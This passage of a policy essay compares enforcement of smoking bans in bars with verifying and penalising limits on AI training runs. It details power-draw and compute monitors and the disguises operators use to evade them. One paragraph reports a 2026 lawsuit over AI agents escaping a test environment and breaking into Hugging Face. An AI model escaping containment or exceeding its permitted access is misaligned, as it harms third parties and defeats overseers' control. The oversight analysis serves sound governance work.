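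An operator could falsify the log, so the verifier would choose some of the recorded jobs and run them again to see whether they gave the recorded results. In a training run, the developer would save copies of the model's parameters at intervals, and the verifier would repeat the computation between one copy and the next. If a share f of the entries is false and the verifier re-runs n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

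1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of entries are false, 60 re-runs give a 95% chance of catching the operator. If 1% are false, it takes about 300. Sampling can therefore expose a substantially false log with relatively few re-runs, but it cannot reveal work that the operator left out. To detect omitted work, the verifier needs independent figures for the number of chips and how heavily they were used.

A verifier who re-runs a job also has to decide how close a match is close enough, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time. Baker and colleagues list a further unsolved problem, which is how to recognise code and data designed to pass the re-run while misrepresenting the real work.

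The location of the check matters because the verifier needs the developer's code and data, which are trade secrets and sometimes state secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. The developer would first hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data without revealing them. Later the developer would load the data into the neutral centre, where software would confirm that they matched the string, check them against the rules, and release only the result. Nobody has yet built such a centre, and its contents would make it an especially attractive target for spies.

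### Reading the power supply

Inspectors could use sensors on the electricity supply to check what chips are doing without seeing the code. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, but researchers produced several that autumn.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Using only these recordings, their software distinguished training from inference (ordinary use of a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the brief, quieter phase in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

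They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. After they hardened the software with examples of other disguises, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at the parameter update, which raised the rate to at least 98%. A determined operator would presumably keep looking for new disguises.

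*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. The software caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A regulator could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. But Kimpson tested only one chip, so this is a guess.

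Kimpson's method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator slips some training into the recording, the monitor can miss later training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can test the monitor with a known training job, but Kimpson found that this does not always expose the fault. A health officer can recognise the smell of smoke without the landlord's help.

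A meter on the power supply to a whole data centre would be much less intrusive than probes on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether it would be enough to detect training. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls at the same rate. That rate drifts as some chips slow down or heat up, so the team borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency changes.

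In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. At that false-alarm rate, a compliant data centre would trigger about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence from a whole day, which let them set the rate at 0.1% per run. A regulator watching 1,000 compliant data centres would then wrongly accuse about one.

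The researchers simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and most hardly worked. The strongest hid the run in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In an experiment with a small model, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same performance, or 81% more after the team tuned the training settings. Another version of the disguise took 267% more, and the method caught every run that used it within six hours.

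A rich developer that had already decided to break the law might be willing to pay for nearly twice the compute. Monitoring it for longer might not catch it either. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs with the strongest disguise, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would probably never have flagged them.

All of these power readings came from a simulation, which is the main reason for caution. The model of training follows published measurements, but the team devised the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms. Operators may install equipment that smooths the power supply for the sake of the grid, and this could hide the signal unless the meter was on the same side of the equipment as the chips.

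A more basic problem for a training-run limit is that the meter detects that somebody is training a model, while a cap depends on how large the run is. A data centre permitted to do smaller runs would show the same kind of rhythm as one breaking the law.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy use is a poor guide to the size of a training run. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. An operator can therefore hide work within the energy that the declared work could plausibly have used. In a demonstration, they hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity. Their theoretical upper limit was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

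Re-running the declared work on trusted hardware would cut the upper limit to 34%, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet determine. With several further assumptions, the limit falls to 5.9%. If that share held for 10,000 H100s over a year, roughly 10^25 FLOP could still be hidden, ten times the MIRI draft's cap.

Power sensors look most useful where the operator has declared that it does no training. Inspectors could also use them to decide which data centres to examine more closely, as Irish officers used complaint calls to target their inspections.

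### Restricting or redesigning the hardware

An authority could make forbidden runs physically difficult instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. People could still use a finished model over the slow connections, because they exchange mostly text with it, but training across pods would be difficult because the chips have to exchange adjustments to the model's parameters, which takes much more bandwidth.

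Training a model with 100 billion parameters would require exchanging 200 gigabytes per step, at two bytes for each parameter's adjustment. At 1 gigabyte a second, a limit that Ansari traces to a US Commerce Department request for comment, one exchange would take more than three minutes, compared with about a second for a normal training step. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they would not need to see any code.

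Pods would suit high compute limits better than low ones. A single pod of 128 H100s running at half speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, but would need 50 years to reach 10^26. Developers are also learning to train with far less communication between chips. Ansari cites research that cuts the necessary bandwidth a hundredfold, and knows of no analysis showing which limit would block the largest runs while allowing other heavy computing.

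Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100s already contain counters, but the counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. A stronger design would put a separate security processor beside the AI chip, in a casing that destroys the processor's secret keys or disables the chip if anyone breaks in. The processor could count FLOP, save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with.

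Whichever side built such a device, the other would have to trust it. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China could therefore never be sure that a counter inside an American chip had no second purpose. Simpler devices outside the chip, such as monitors on network cables, would be easier for both governments to examine and could be made with older manufacturing technology.

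### What is ready

The methods that need the least development are mostly those that reveal the least about what chips are computing:

| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips exist and who has them | Factory, sales and shipping records | Near term |
| Satellite and grid data | Where large power users are | None from the operator | Available now, but imprecise |
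| Physical count and cameras | That declared chips are present | Entry to the building | Available now |
| Compute accounting and re-runs | What the chips did | Logs, with code and data in a trusted facility | Needs development |
| Power meter for the whole site | That large-scale training is probably under way | The site's supply cable | Tested in simulation |
| Current probe on each chip | That a chip is doing undeclared work | Every chip's supply cable | Tested on single chips |
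| Pods with limited bandwidth | That chips in different pods cannot easily train together | Network cables | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Security processor beside the chip | How much the chip computed, and for what | Installation on every chip | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Counter built into the chip | How much the chip computed | New chip designs | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread |

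The times for the two kinds of hardware are estimates from Scher and Thiergart and from Ansari. Nobody has yet built either kind to the necessary standard.

Researchers disagree about whether governments could verify such a limit soon. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They agree that most of the methods need years of research, but argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. For example, a state that let foreign inspectors live at its data centres and read its logs would need fewer advanced sensors. Such access is a political question, however, and Harack and colleagues have good reason to assume that many states would not agree to it.

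Combining methods would help in the meantime. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, three technical and three that rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. If a power meter missed 13% of disguised runs and interviews missed half, 6.5% would escape both, provided the two failures were unrelated. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until research advances substantially. Until then, detection would depend heavily on people.

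### Inspectors and secrets

Most proposals for AI inspections are modelled on arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines accounts of nuclear material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Its inspectors are specialists, unlike an Irish health officer, who checks a bar's fridges as well as looking for smoke. Arms-control treaties can also allow few visits. New START permitted each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, while Irish officers made that many smoking checks in a morning.

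Data centres might need inspectors on site day and night. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that external probes would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so having one American and one Chinese inspector at each of 100 data centres would require about 1,000. They would need to understand chips and networks, and AI companies would be competing to hire them. Sealed meters and cameras could considerably reduce the number of inspectors needed.

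Money and staff are probably not the main obstacle, because the cost would still be modest for this industry. At an assumed $300,000 each, 1,000 inspectors would cost $300 million a year, about a tenth of the price of one cluster of 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

Access is a much bigger problem in a data centre than in a pub. A pub is open to the public every evening, and whether its customers are smoking is no secret. A data centre may hold the parameters of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copied them would have the model. It may also hold military or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. They advise governments not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could one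 day enter the facilities without seeing the equipment.

Some of the proposed devices could disable a chip as well as monitor it, and countries that import their chips may also not want a foreign power to be able to switch off their computers. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of member states and cannot shut down their nuclear facilities remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the danger of abuse but could also delay the response to a run that takes only a few weeks.

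A national limit would avoid some of these difficulties. MIRI says domestic companies tend to be less willing than rival states to break the law, so some of the tools would be excessive. A national regulator's work would be closer to a tax audit than to a smoking inspection. The regulator could have the power to enter a data centre, demand its logs and question staff under penalty of perjury. If the developer rented its chips, the regulator could also compare the logs with the compute provider's billing records, which Ansari regards as usable today.

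## Fines, licence loss and the profit from breaking the rule

Catching a violation changes little unless the violator loses something by it. Economists usually express this as a deterrence condition, an idea they trace to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. A party that weighs only money will comply when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being punished, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Punishment takes more than detection, because an authority also has to prove the violation and decide to act on it. If inspectors detect half of all violations and the authorities penalise half of those, p is 25%.

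When the fine is smaller than the gain, inspections cannot make up the difference, because p never exceeds 100%.

The condition leaves out other reasons a publican may comply, such as habit, respect for the law or fear of a bad reputation in the neighbourhood. It also leaves out differences in how people treat risk, since a small chance of ruin may deter some owners but not others.

### Small fines in bars

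California fines people $100 for a first violation of its workplace smoking law, $200 for a second and $500 for a third. After that, local officials can refer an employer to the state's workplace safety agency, which has imposed higher fines.

Suppose a bar earns an extra $50 a night by letting customers smoke. A $100 fine would deter the owner only if the chance of punishment on any given night were above 50%. Irish bars, which were checked often by international standards, each had about 2.4 checks a year, or a 0.65% chance per night. At that rate the fine would have to exceed about $7,700, even if every failed check led to a fine.

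If only money mattered, a Californian bar could have treated the fines as a running cost. In 2002, people were indeed still smoking in a quarter of stand-alone bars in Los Angeles County. But comparing the fines with the profit from allowing smoking does not explain well why the other three-quarters complied.

Thomson and Wilson report that the New Zealand authorities took legal action against four publicans in the first year of the ban on smoking in bars. A court fined one of them NZ$9,000. The April 2005 survey had found people smoking in 2.6% of bars. If the same share of the country's more than 9,900 licensed premises were breaking the law, that would be about 260 premises, each with roughly a 1.5% chance of legal action in the year. If every case ended in a NZ$9,000 fine, the expected fine would be about NZ$140, and a bar could easily make more than that by keeping a few regular customers.

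Part of the explanation may be that owners had less to gain from cheating than they expected. New Zealand's hospitality association had predicted heavy losses, but sales in bars and clubs were 0.6% higher in the first nine months of 2005 than in the same months of 2004. The share of non-smokers who went to a bar at least monthly rose from 35% to 49%. But these are national averages, and the association's local branches said the ban had hurt traditional and rural pubs. The sales figures also don't measure what a bar could earn by being the only one in town that allowed smoking.

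### Cyprus and the €85 ticket

A small fine works better on smokers than on owners because a smoker gains so little from breaking the rule. If smoking at the table instead of going outside is worth 50 cents to somebody, an €85 fine deters them once the chance of getting one passes 0.6%.

Cyprus introduced tickets of that size when it banned smoking in enclosed public places on 1 January 2010. A court could fine the smoker or the owner up to €2,000, and an owner who failed to put up signs could be fined up to €1,000. According to Christophi, Paisi and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of the Cyprus comprehensive smoking ban on air quality*, the police carried out 48,900 inspections that year. Ireland, with about five times the population, carried out fewer in the first year of its ban.

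Cypriot police issued 6,449 on-the-spot fines and sent 91 cases to court. They reported 4,175 customers, 2,336 owners and 29 employees. Discos and clubs produced 39.4 fines per 100 checks, although one check can lead to several fines.

Christophi and colleagues took readings in 21 cafés, restaurants and bars before the ban and again in the spring of 2010. The median level of fine particles from tobacco smoke fell from 161 micrograms per cubic metre to 3. They conclude that strict enforcement was a key reason for the drop. That is plausible, but they had no similar country with lax enforcement for comparison, and they did not return to any nightclubs, where the police were finding the most trouble.

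### The threat to a liquor licence

One of the four New Zealand publicans lost their liquor licence for three weeks because of conduct that included allowing smoking indoors. For most bars that would be worse than the NZ$9,000 fine. A bar that cannot sell alcohol still has to pay its rent, and perhaps its staff, while its regulars go to other bars. If it normally earns more than NZ$3,000 a week after paying for the drinks, a three-week suspension costs it more than the fine.

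The cost of a suspension also rises with the size of the business. A fine that would ruin a village pub may be one good evening's takings for a large nightclub, but either business would lose all its alcohol sales while its licence was suspended.

Suspending a licence also works on people who cannot pay a fine. Another of the four publicans ended the legal action by filing for bankruptcy. An authority cannot collect more in fines than the offender has, but it can suspend the licence of a bar that is deep in debt.

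We don't know how much the threat of losing a licence contributed to compliance. One suspension, partly for other conduct, is very little evidence, and we can't distinguish publicans who obeyed to protect their licences from those who obeyed for other reasons.

### Guatemala after five years

Guatemala's 2009 smoking ban carried substantial fines. It covered enclosed public places and workplaces, including bars and restaurants, and did not allow smoking sections. But the Ministry of Health, which was responsible for enforcing it, had only two inspectors for the whole country, and they also had to enforce 16 other environmental health standards.

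*Compliance to the smoke-free law in Guatemala 5-years after implementation* (Barnoya, Monzon and colleagues, 2016) compared nicotine in the air of Guatemala City's bars and restaurants before the law took effect, six months later and five years later. In 2014 the researchers left two small monitors in each of 9 bars and 12 restaurants for seven days. They used the same method as in the earlier rounds, but in different venues.

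| | 2006, before the law | 2009, six months after | 2014, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that detected nicotine | 100% | 85% | 43% |
| Median in bars (micrograms per cubic metre) | 4.58 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Median in restaurants (micrograms per cubic metre) | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The median had doubled since 2009, and Barnoya and colleagues conclude from this that compliance in bars was getting worse. The evidence is weak because the increase was not statistically significant and the geometric mean, an average that a few extreme readings affect less, fell from 0.32 to 0.23. The last round covered only nine bars, so compliance could have been getting better or worse.

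Other results show more clearly that venues were ignoring the law. Fifteen of the 21 still had a smoking section five years after the law banned such sections, and five had no "No smoking" sign. Yet 88% of the owners and staff who answered a questionnaire supported the law, up from 63% in 2009.

The researchers then worked out what an inspector could have collected from these venues over the two months of the study. Guatemalan law sets the fines as multiples of the daily minimum wage, which was $10.32:

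- smoking indoors: 100 days' wages, or $1,032, at 11 venues;
- a smoking section: 200 days' wages, or $2,064, at 15 venues;
- no sign: 150 days' wages, or $1,548, at 5 venues.

The stated total is $50,012, but the parts add up to $50,052. A missing sign costs a venue 50% more than letting people smoke.

The average is about $2,400 per venue, far more than a Cypriot ticket. A bar that committed all three violations would have owed $4,644, or 450 days' pay at the minimum wage. The fines were large enough to matter to a bar, but with two inspectors for the whole country, the chance of being caught was close to zero, and so was the expected penalty.

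Barnoya and colleagues blame a lack of political will more than a lack of money, because enforcement would bring in revenue. That revenue, $50,012, would pay 13 people the minimum wage for a year. But it would shrink as venues began to comply, so a ministry could not rely on it for long. The ministry would also have to collect the fines, and owners might contest them.

### Penalties in AI laws and bills

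Most existing penalties for AI developers concern paperwork because the laws mostly regulate paperwork. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty section of SB 53, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes certain false statements or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

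New York's RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed caps of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the final stakes "modest".

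The act also has a requirement closer to a licence, which bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If H100s rent for $2 an hour each, a developer renting 100,000 of them would spend the equivalent of that $1,000 daily penalty every 18 seconds.

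The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is the higher figure when turnover is above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider proportionality when setting the amount.

The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the nearest European equivalent to taking away a liquor licence. Stan reports that draft legislation US senators were negotiating in September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models. Both powers cover a model's release or sale, so a developer might still be able to use it internally.

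Two bills in the U.S. Congress have heavier penalties. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme, and forbid them to release a model if they don't. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest penalties. Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means dissolution, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. They compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

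### The suit against OpenAI

Prosecutors can also use laws that were not written for AI. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If each incident were one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000. If the court instead treated a million misled users as a million violations by each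 defendant, it would be $5 billion.

Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

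Making offenders surrender their profits is useful against rich ones because the penalty grows with the gain, but it does not deter by itself. Violators who are caught end up no worse off than if they had complied, and the rest keep their profits, so breaking the rule is still profitable on average unless there is also a fine. Profits from training a model may also be hard to identify, particularly if the developer has so far used the model only for its own research.

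### What an illegal training run might be worth

Lawmakers could attach penalties of the same size to a training-run limit. Whether these penalties would deter a developer depends on what the run is worth.

At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, and a developer would spend that much only if it expected to earn more. Suppose, for illustration, that the finished model would bring in $1 billion after costs and that the company has an annual turnover of $20 billion.

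If a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover gains $1 billion by breaking the rule, a $1 million fine is 0.1% of the gain and about what the developer would pay for five hours on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Even the EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be only $600 million, so the developer would still profit if the authorities caught and fined it every time.

The calculation changes if the authorities also make the developer delete the model before it has earned anything. The developer then loses the gain (G) and the money it spent on computing (C), and pays the fine (F) as well. It complies when

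p > G / (G + C + F)

| Penalty, if a training-run limit used it | Amount | Share of the gain | Chance of punishment needed if the model is also deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.1% | 90% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.3% | 90% |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, minimum for one year | $365 million | 37% | 68% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 60% | 58% |
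| Dissolution of a company worth $100 billion | $100 billion | 100 times the gain | 1% |

For the two state laws, nearly all the deterrence comes from deleting the model. In this example, restoring the original RAISE Act's $30 million fine, which the governor cut tenfold, would lower the chance of punishment needed to deter a violation only from 90% to 88%. Deleting a model is like revoking a liquor licence because the loss grows with the value of the business.

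A 90% chance of punishment is very hard to achieve. The power meter that caught at least 87% of disguised runs in simulation would fall short even if every detection led to a penalty. Deletion is also hard to enforce because the developer could keep a hidden copy of the parameters. If the case took a year, the model might have earned much of its $1 billion by then.

The results depend on the assumed gain and the company's turnover. If the model were worth $10 billion, the chance of punishment needed to deter a violation would be 93% for the EU fine with deletion and 9% for dissolution. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a fine of 3% of group turnover would be about $12 billion. A specialist AI company with an equally valuable model but much lower sales would face a far smaller fine.

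Some developers also expect more from a model than profit. A company that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals might accept odds that look bad in this table.

### Whether anyone would impose the severest penalties

In theory, the threat of dissolution deters even with a 1% chance of punishment, but only if developers believe that a government would carry it out. They have reason to doubt it, because dissolving a leading AI company would put thousands of people out of work and cut off innocent customers, possibly including parts of the government. A judge might well look for a way to avoid it.

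Lawmakers may also never enact such penalties. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders and Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules. New York cut its fines before its law took effect.

European regulators have been slow to fine large technology companies. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025. On AI, the Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance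 dialogues" with developers, and that it may use fines where dialogue is not enough.

This kind of patience makes sense when the aim is to improve a company's safety documents. Health officials were similarly patient with pubs, giving warnings and grace periods before prosecuting. But this patience works badly for a limit on training runs, because a large run can finish in three weeks.

If every violation carries the same severe penalty, such as dissolution, a company that has exceeded a cap by 1% has nothing more to lose by exceeding it tenfold. It also has a strong reason to hide an accidental violation. Penalties that rise with the size of the violation would give it some reason to stop and report it. A legal minimum, like the $1 million a day in Hawley's bill, could keep the smallest penalties from being trivial.

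An unlikely penalty can still deter if it is large enough. In the $1 billion example, suppose the company has $100 billion to lose and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting and proving the violation. The government would then need to dissolve only about one in 50 of the companies proven guilty to satisfy the condition. But a start-up close to failure, training on rented chips, might have almost nothing to lose, and could escape a fine through bankruptcy, as the New Zealand publican did.

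### Prison and the people who decide

Personal liability is the main answer to these objections. Shareholders pay a company's fine, and the executives who ordered the illegal run may have left the company by then. Those executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. A court may also find it easier to imprison two executives than to close a company with millions of customers, so the threat of prison is more believable.

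An executive who owned 1% of the company might personally gain $10 million from a run worth $1 billion. Many people who were already rich would refuse that gain if it came with a 10% chance of several years in prison. The deterrence condition cannot settle whether that risk would deter an executive, because it requires a monetary value for years of freedom, but most executives presumably set that value high.

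Smoke-free laws have always relied partly on personal liability. Almost two-thirds of the people the Cypriot police reported were customers, and most of the rest were owners. The police could easily tell who was responsible because the smoker was holding the cigarette.

In an AI company, responsibility would be much harder to prove. Hundreds of people might contribute to a training run, and a chief executive could say that somebody else handled compliance, as Jensen Huang did about Nvidia's export controls. Lawmakers could partly solve this by requiring a named executive to sign a statement of the FLOP used in each large run. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the executive knew the figure was false, which is simpler than working out who approved what.

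The threat of prison could also make witnesses less willing to talk. An engineer who discovered halfway through a run that it was illegal would have to confess to taking part in order to report it. American competition law addresses the same problem in price-fixing cases. The first member of a cartel to report it can escape prosecution, and so can employees who cooperate. A training-run limit could include the same protection for the first insider who came forward.

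## Exemptions, definitions and thresholds

Penalties do not apply to someone who stays within the law. Tax lawyers distinguish evasion, not paying tax that is due, from avoidance, arranging one's affairs so that less tax is due. A publican who lets customers smoke in a smoke-free bar is evading the ban, while one who takes down a wall so that the bar no longer counts as enclosed is avoiding it. Inspectors and fines work against evasion, but avoidance depends mostly on how lawmakers wrote the rule. AI developers can afford very good lawyers to help them avoid limits on training runs.

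### Spain and Portugal

Spain's January 2006 smoking ban covered offices, shops and public transport, but the owner of a bar or restaurant smaller than 100 square metres could decide whether to allow smoking. Larger venues could use up to 30% of their floor space for a separate smoking area. *Impact of the Spanish Smoking Law on Exposure to Second-Hand Smoke*, a study of hospitality workers, cites an estimate that only 10–20% of small venues chose to go smoke-free.

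*Impact of the Spanish Smoking Law on Exposure to Secondhand Smoke* compares nicotine in the air of 398 premises before and after the law. Nicotine fell by 96.7% in bars and restaurants that became smoke-free, but the researchers found no significant change where smoking was still allowed, including in discotheques and pubs. A compliance rate would have been a poor measure of air quality in Spanish bars, because a small bar full of smoke counted as compliant.

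The exemption spread to other countries. Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández (2011), in *The so-called "Spanish model"*, found that at least nine European and five Latin American countries introduced similar partial bans between 2006 and 2011. They also searched tobacco company archives and found that the Spanish rules closely resembled two programmes that Philip Morris had run in the 1990s to head off smoking bans. One promoted separate smoking areas, and the other promoted ventilation instead of separation in small bars. The resemblance suggests that lawmakers should ask who proposed an exemption, though it does not prove that Philip Morris wrote the Spanish law.

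One exemption can also lead to another. Many German states let larger venues have smoking rooms. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this unfairly disadvantaged one-room pubs, according to *Smoke-Free Laws and Direct Democracy Initiatives on Smoking Bans in Germany*. Most states then exempted those pubs if they were smaller than 75 square metres. Spain, by contrast, removed its exemptions for bars and restaurants in January 2011.

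Portugal's 2008 law followed the Spanish pattern. For *Patterns of Adherence to and Compliance with the Portuguese Smoke-Free Law* (2014), Reis, Namorado and colleagues sent observers to 1,412 venues, mostly in 2010. About 76% of the venues had banned smoking altogether, but only 30% of bars, pubs and discos had. The observers scored each venue against a checklist, from 0% for full compliance to 100% for breaking every requirement. Scores averaged 7.6% for venues with a total ban, 19.7% for those with a designated smoking area and 33.6% for those that allowed smoking throughout.

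Each type of venue had a different checklist, so the worse scores under partial rules may not mean that people obey those rules less. Where smoking was allowed, the list covered only signs and ventilation, so a broken fan alone could add 33 percentage points to the score. The list for venues that banned smoking also covered smokers, ashtrays, smells and cigarette butts, so one missing sign counted for much less.

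The study's 56.7% figure for bars and discos with designated smoking areas is the share that scored at or above the average for all venues with such areas, not the share that broke the law. It amounts to 17 of about 30 venues. The Portuguese results are better evidence that partial rules give owners more requirements to get wrong. For example, 14 of the 150 large venues allowed smoking throughout, although the law let only small venues do so.

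A delayed start is a temporary exemption. Turkey gave bars and restaurants until July 2009 to comply with a law it had passed in 2008, and observers later saw people smoking in four-fifths of the bars and nightclubs they visited. Navas-Acien and colleagues think staggered start dates can cause confusion but accept that nobody can know whether a single date would have worked better. California also gave bars extra time, and compliance there improved for years afterwards.

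### The Dutch exemption

The Netherlands tried a full ban, then an exemption, then a full ban again, so it provides the best evidence of what an exemption does to compliance. The ban reached bars and restaurants on 1 July 2008. Government inspectors found people smoking in 26% of cafés that winter and in 41% by spring 2010, according to Peelen, Sheikh and colleagues (2016), in *Tobacco control policies and perinatal health*. (A Dutch café is essentially a pub.)

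Research described by the University of Groningen (2016) shows the same trend with different figures, with compliance in pubs falling from 86% to 63%. The researcher, Bantema, collected more than 400 questionnaires and interviewed 23 pub owners. Enforcement was inconsistent, and the owners saw customers leave for nearby pubs that still had ashtrays on the tables.

In February 2010 the Supreme Court confirmed that the ban covered pubs whose owners had no employees. In November 2010 the government exempted such pubs if they were no larger than 70 square metres, and it put the exemption into law in July 2011. According to news reports cited by Schneider and colleagues, over 3,000 of about 5,500 bars were exempt.

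Larger bars soon began to allow smoking too, according to DutchNews' *Smoking ban widely ignored, ashtrays are back in half the bars* (2010). Inspectors found smoking in 28% of the bars they visited in June 2010 and in 51% by December. The 28% is hard to reconcile with the 41% from that spring, so the true rise may have been smaller. If the 51% includes newly exempt bars, some of the smoking was legal.

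The Dutch government had expected compliance to improve once the most resentful café owners were exempt from the smoking ban. In the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het nader verslag* (2014), a reply to questions from the lower house of parliament, it conceded that this had not happened. Owners of slightly larger cafés complained that the exemption favoured their smaller competitors, and they kept breaking the ban. Enforcement also slowed, because inspectors first had to establish a café's floor area and whether it had staff.

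The anti-smoking association Clean Air Nederland challenged the exemption, and on 10 October 2014 the Supreme Court struck it down because it conflicted with Article 8 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. According to a government memorandum to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, the court held that the treaty's duty to protect people from smoke applied directly in Dutch law. In 2019 the court banned smoking rooms in bars and restaurants on the same ground.

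Breuer&Intraval's *Inventarisatie naleefniveau rookvrije horeca voorjaar 2022* (2022) gives the share of venues where observers saw nobody smoking on evening and night visits, with 100 to 110 venues of each type in each round:

| | Cafés | Discotheques | Cafés serving meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2011 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Spring 2012 | 51% | 66% | 84% |
| Spring 2013 | 65% | 64% | 89% |
| Spring 2014 | 77% | 82% | 97% |
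| Spring 2015, after the ruling | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Spring 2022 | 96% | 97% | 99% |

It is unclear from the survey whether it included exempt cafés, but it probably left most of them out before the ruling. The government reported that only 43% of exempt cafés were smoke-free in autumn 2013. If exempt cafés had made up 55% of the sample, as they did of Dutch bars, the overall rate could have been at most 69%, even with perfect compliance everywhere else. So the rise from 77% to 96% probably includes improvement at many cafés that had never been exempt.

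That fits the view that the exemption encouraged others to break the ban, but enforcement had also become much tougher. The government doubled fines in 2011 and added 17 inspector posts in January 2014, and the rate in cafés rose by 27 percentage points while the exemption was still in force. The full ban of 2008 had gone badly when enforcement was weak. The Dutch record therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that the exemption did not get anyone else to comply and made the inspectors' work harder.

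The MIRI draft's exceptions for uses such as medicine carry a similar risk. An inspector who found a large training run would have to establish what the model was for before deciding whether the run was illegal. Competitors of an exempted developer would also have a reason to ask for their own exceptions.

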